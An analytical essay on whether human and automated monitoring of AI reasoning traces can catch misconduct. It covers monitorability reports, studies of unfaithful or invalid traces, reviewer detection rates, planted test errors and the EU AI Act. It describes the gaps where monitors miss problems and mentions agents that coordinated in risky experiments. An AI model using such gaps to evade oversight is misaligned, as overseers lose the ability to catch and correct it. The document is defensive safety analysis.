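Korbak and colleagues present monitoring reasoning traces as an extra layer of safety. They accept that traces are incomplete, that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

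The proposal by Korbak and colleagues depends less on human readers than it may seem to, because an automated monitor scans the reasoning traces first and flags suspicious cases, which can then get a closer review. They make no recommendation on whether to show traces to users. Users who saw the traces could report problems, but developers might then feel pressure to train models to write traces that look safe, which would make the traces less informative.

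Developers have since put the idea into practice. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitoring only a model's actions and outputs worked far worse than monitoring its reasoning, and that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". OpenAI also monitors the reasoning of agents it uses internally. Shah and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind describe a tentative industry consensus that readable reasoning is worth preserving in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks developers to publish tests of how well others can monitor their models' reasoning in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

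Model reasoning may not stay readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe), but predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable.

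### From a trace to an intervention

A human reader can prevent harm only if the trace contains the problem and someone opens the trace, reads the relevant part, recognises the problem and acts. The table gives invented probabilities for the first four of these five conditions, each assuming the earlier ones are met.

| Condition | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The trace contains the problem | 0.6 | 0.60 |
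| Someone opens the trace | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| They read the relevant part | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| They recognise the problem | 0.6 | 0.09 |

Although each probability is at least a half, readers recognise only 9% of the problems. If they act on four out of five of the problems they recognise, they intervene in about 7% of cases.

Suppose that a company makes everyone open the trace, which doubles the second probability to 1. The chance of recognition also doubles, to 18%, but only if the new readers are as diligent as the old ones. They probably aren't, since they would not have opened the trace by choice. If they read the relevant part only 20% of the time, the chance of recognition is

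0.6 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) × 0.6 = 0.126

or about 13%. In the dropout experiment, the explanations were always on the screen, and most people still seem to have left much of the text unread. Even perfect readers could not find more than 60% of the problems, because the other traces don't contain them.

A 9% chance of recognition is more useful for catching repeated behavior than a single irreversible action. If a model does the same thing 20 times and each trace gives an independent 9% chance of recognition, the chance that someone notices at least once is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%, compared with 9% for a single action. The 85% figure would be lower if the model's traces tended to leave out that kind of problem.

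The real probabilities are unknown. To estimate the first, researchers would need a collection of misconduct found by other means, including cases that left no sign in the trace. Some experiments on explanations measured opening, reading or recognition, but in different people doing different tasks. Multiplying their results would not give a meaningful estimate, because each probability has to be measured among people who completed the earlier steps.

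### Does the trace contain the problem?

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared what nine open models wrote with their internal states. At each step, the researchers used the internal state to estimate how much probability the model already gave to the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps.

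The most common mismatch was a step that the model wrote after its internal answer had settled. Such steps made up 58% of the mismatches but a much smaller share of all steps. They seem to have contributed little to the models' answers, since replacing their text hardly changed accuracy, while replacing other steps reduced it more.

These steps are hard to identify from the text. Three language models that were given only the traces misclassified 82% of the cases they inspected as a closely related fault, in which a model settles on its answer well before stating it. People who read only the text would probably also struggle to tell which steps mattered.

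The result is less damaging to oversight than the word "performative" suggests. The study measured when models settled on answers to test questions, and a model can settle early without hiding anything harmful. A mathematician who sees an answer at once can still write out a valid proof, and a reader can check it. But a reviewer can't assume that a model was still undecided because its reasoning weighs options at length.

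A reader looking for faulty logic needs to know whether the steps lead to the answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using artificial school mathematics problems for which a program can check every step. They trained very small models on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid reasoning traces. Among correct answers, the share with an invalid trace was 0.5% on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) on the hardest problems, which had 23 operations.

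Just under half of those 750 traces had faults detectable from the text alone, mostly breaches of the required format. The other 384 had correct arithmetic and looked orderly but did not fit the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity. A reader who checked the arithmetic without going back to the problem would have accepted them.

Many of these errors were harmless by chance. In 234 of the 384 traces, the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to have the right value, and in another 119 the model later multiplied the error by zero. The problems used only the numbers from 0 to 22, which makes such coincidences more common than in ordinary mathematics. Puduppully and colleagues also warn against extrapolating directly from such small models to the most advanced ones.

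Defenders of monitoring reply that many tests of faithfulness use tasks the model can do without a reasoning trace. Shah and Farquhar argue that traces are often unfaithful on easy tasks but should be informative on hard ones, where the model cannot reach the answer without them. Korbak makes the same point in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*.

The school mathematics experiment partly supports the defenders. Puduppully and colleagues trained some models on traces that belonged to other problems. These models answered 82% of the problems within the training range correctly, compared with 88% for models trained to write no trace, so the traces were not needed there. On the hardest problems, both kinds of model scored about 17%, compared with 58% for the model trained on proper traces. Real reasoning in the trace mattered when the problems were hard, as the defenders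 predict. But invalid traces were also most common on the hard problems, so a model can depend on its trace and still write an invalid one.

Li and colleagues report that the written and internal answers tended to agree least on the tasks where writing out the reasoning helped most. That result depended heavily on one set of planning problems, and a second statistical test did not confirm it.

Neither experiment measured how often a trace contains signs of misconduct. OpenAI's comparison of monitoring with and without the reasoning comes closer to measuring this, and its results support reading the traces. However, its monitors were automated, so it can't show what a person would notice. The scores proposed in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) have a similar limit, because a language model assigns them. They rate a trace's legibility and its coverage, meaning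 whether it contains all the reasoning a reader needs.

### Would trained safety reviewers do better?

Doctors, crowd workers and programmers are imperfect stand-ins for specialists who read traces to find misconduct. A programmer approving a command wants to get on with the program, whereas a safety reviewer's job is to read. Reviewers can also learn what misconduct looks like and spend longer on difficult cases. The crime analysts, who had plenty of time, noticed incorrect data in a chart.

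Openly stated bad intent should also be easier to recognise than a wrong diagnosis. A doctor has to work out whether an AI's diagnosis is right, but a reader can recognise the intent in "Let's sabotage" without solving anything. Similarly, people could reject the highlighted maze path at a glance when it went through a wall.

But even experienced mammogram readers missed cancers that the AI had left unmarked. Safety reviewers would be in a similar position whenever they read a trace that an automated monitor had passed as harmless. Because most of the traces they read would be harmless, they might also learn to expect no problems, as the coding testers may have done.

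The earlier findings probably apply more to looking for faulty logic than to looking for openly stated intent. A reviewer looking for faulty logic has to go back to the original problem, notice missing steps and avoid being persuaded by an argument because it is fluent. Lay readers, doctors and programmers all had trouble with at least one of these tasks. Training in AI safety also does not teach reviewers the medicine or law they need to check a medical or legal argument.

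Some evidence comes from people whose task is closer to a safety reviewer's. Puduppully and colleagues describe how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents after a hacking incident in 2026. The investigators reported that agents had coordinated and recruited others into risky experiments. So specialists can find important behaviour in traces, at least when they already know something went wrong. The investigation doesn't show how much they would have noticed in routine review.

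Shah and Farquhar summarise their team's research on people who check the facts in AI outputs. Showing these raters evidence found by an AI helped them a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy. The raters were looking for factual errors, so this is indirect evidence about misconduct, but it suggests that people can be swayed by a persuasive rationale even when their task is to review AI output. Neither source reports what share of visible misconduct trained reviewers miss, which is the figure a safety plan needs most.

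### Choosing what people read

An organisation can ask people to read every trace, a random sample, or only the traces that an automated monitor flags. These options can be compared using an invented example in which a company's agents produce 100,000 traces a day, 20 of which contain visible misconduct. A reviewer needs five minutes per trace and recognises 60% of the misconduct they read. The monitor flags 80% of those 20 traces and 1% of the rest.

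| | Traces read per day | Hours of reading | Bad traces read | Bad traces recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every trace | 100,000 | 8,333 | 20 | 12 |
| Random sample of 1% | 1,000 | 83 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Flagged traces | 1,016 | 85 | 16 | 9.6 |

Reading every trace would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. The estimate of 12 recognised cases is also optimistic, because only one trace in 5,000 would be bad and few people could stay alert for that long. Reading every trace makes more sense for a small number of drastic actions, such as deleting a company's records, where a reviewer can read each one before the agent proceeds.

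The flagged traces take about the same time to read as the random sample and yield 80 times as many recognised cases. But reviewers who see only flagged traces will never find the four bad ones that the monitor misses each day. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged traces a day could reveal them, but it would include one only about every 25 days on average, so random sampling is better for learning what a model commonly does than for catching rare acts.

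An organisation can use planted errors to measure how well its reviewers catch misconduct. It adds traces with known misconduct to the queue and counts how many the reviewers report, much as Anthropic placed one dangerous command in each tester's session. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted cases, their estimated detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If the organisation also plants cases among the traces that go to the monitor, it can estimate how often the monitor misses misconduct without waiting for real misses.

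Planting bad traces may also keep reviewers alert. With 50 planted cases a day in the flagged queue, bad traces rise from about one in 64 to one in 16, and in experiments people have generally caught more bad requests when these were common. The main risk is that planted cases are more obvious than real ones, which would make reviewers look better than they are. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted style. The organisation needs to include subtle cases, change them often, and record false alarms as well, since a reviewer who reports everything would catch every planted case.

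Of these options, flagged cases with planted errors and a small random sample seem the best use of limited reading time. But a flag is a form of AI advice, and a monitor's written reasons or confidence score could sway the reviewer just as explanations swayed the raters in Shah and Farquhar's summary. It would be safer to show the suspicious passage beside the record of the agent's actions, and let the reviewer reach a judgement before seeing the monitor's.

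### Recording what a reviewer has viewed

Planted errors show how many problems a reviewer misses, but not whether the reviewer skipped the passage or read it without seeing anything wrong. Records of what the reviewer looked at could distinguish these cases. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which lines on a screen a programmer looks at, and for how long. One version works in a code editor. Another runs in a browser and also covers conversations with an AI assistant, so the same approach could in principle cover reasoning traces.

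The system stores each visit to a line together with the text that was on the screen. It can highlight the lines a person has viewed or fade blocks of code they have already looked at, which would make the unread parts of a long trace stand out. Albarazi and colleagues designed it mainly to tell AI assistants and researchers what programmers have read, not to audit reviewers.

The webcam paper treats a visit as an estimate of exposure, not as evidence of understanding. It does not yet evaluate how accurately the webcam identifies single lines during normal reading, and its demonstration used a mouse pointer and invented content in place of participants' gaze. As with laboratory eye trackers, the most useful finding would be that someone never looked at a passage, but webcam errors could make even that unreliable for a single line. If an employer required a complete viewing record, reviewers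 might also move their eyes over every line without reading it.

Recording gaze poses considerable privacy risks. The prototype keeps no camera video and by default stores its recordings on the user's computer, but those recordings can contain confidential code, private conversations and detailed records of how someone works. An optional feature also logs when the webcam detects closed eyes. An employer could use such data not just to check whether reviewers read a trace, but to compare their speed or look for signs of tiredness. Logging which sections a reviewer opens and how far they scroll is less precise, but it needs no camera and may be enough to show that they never reached part of the trace. An organisation that records gaze could show the results only to the reviewer, as a reminder of what is still unread, and use planted errors to measure performance.

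### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats automation bias as a problem for human oversight. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of certain medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

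The article doesn't require anyone to read a reasoning trace, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider might address automation bias with a warning in the manual, but knowing about the bias does not ensure that people will check. In one condition of the personnel selection study, people who knew about system errors did not clearly check more than the control group. A test with planted errors would be much better evidence that oversight works.

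Readable reasoning comes up in a different part of the EU's rules, the code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Under the code, developers file their monitorability reports with the EU's AI Office, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). Those reports concern whether others can monitor a model's reasoning, whereas Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a particular system.

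Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.
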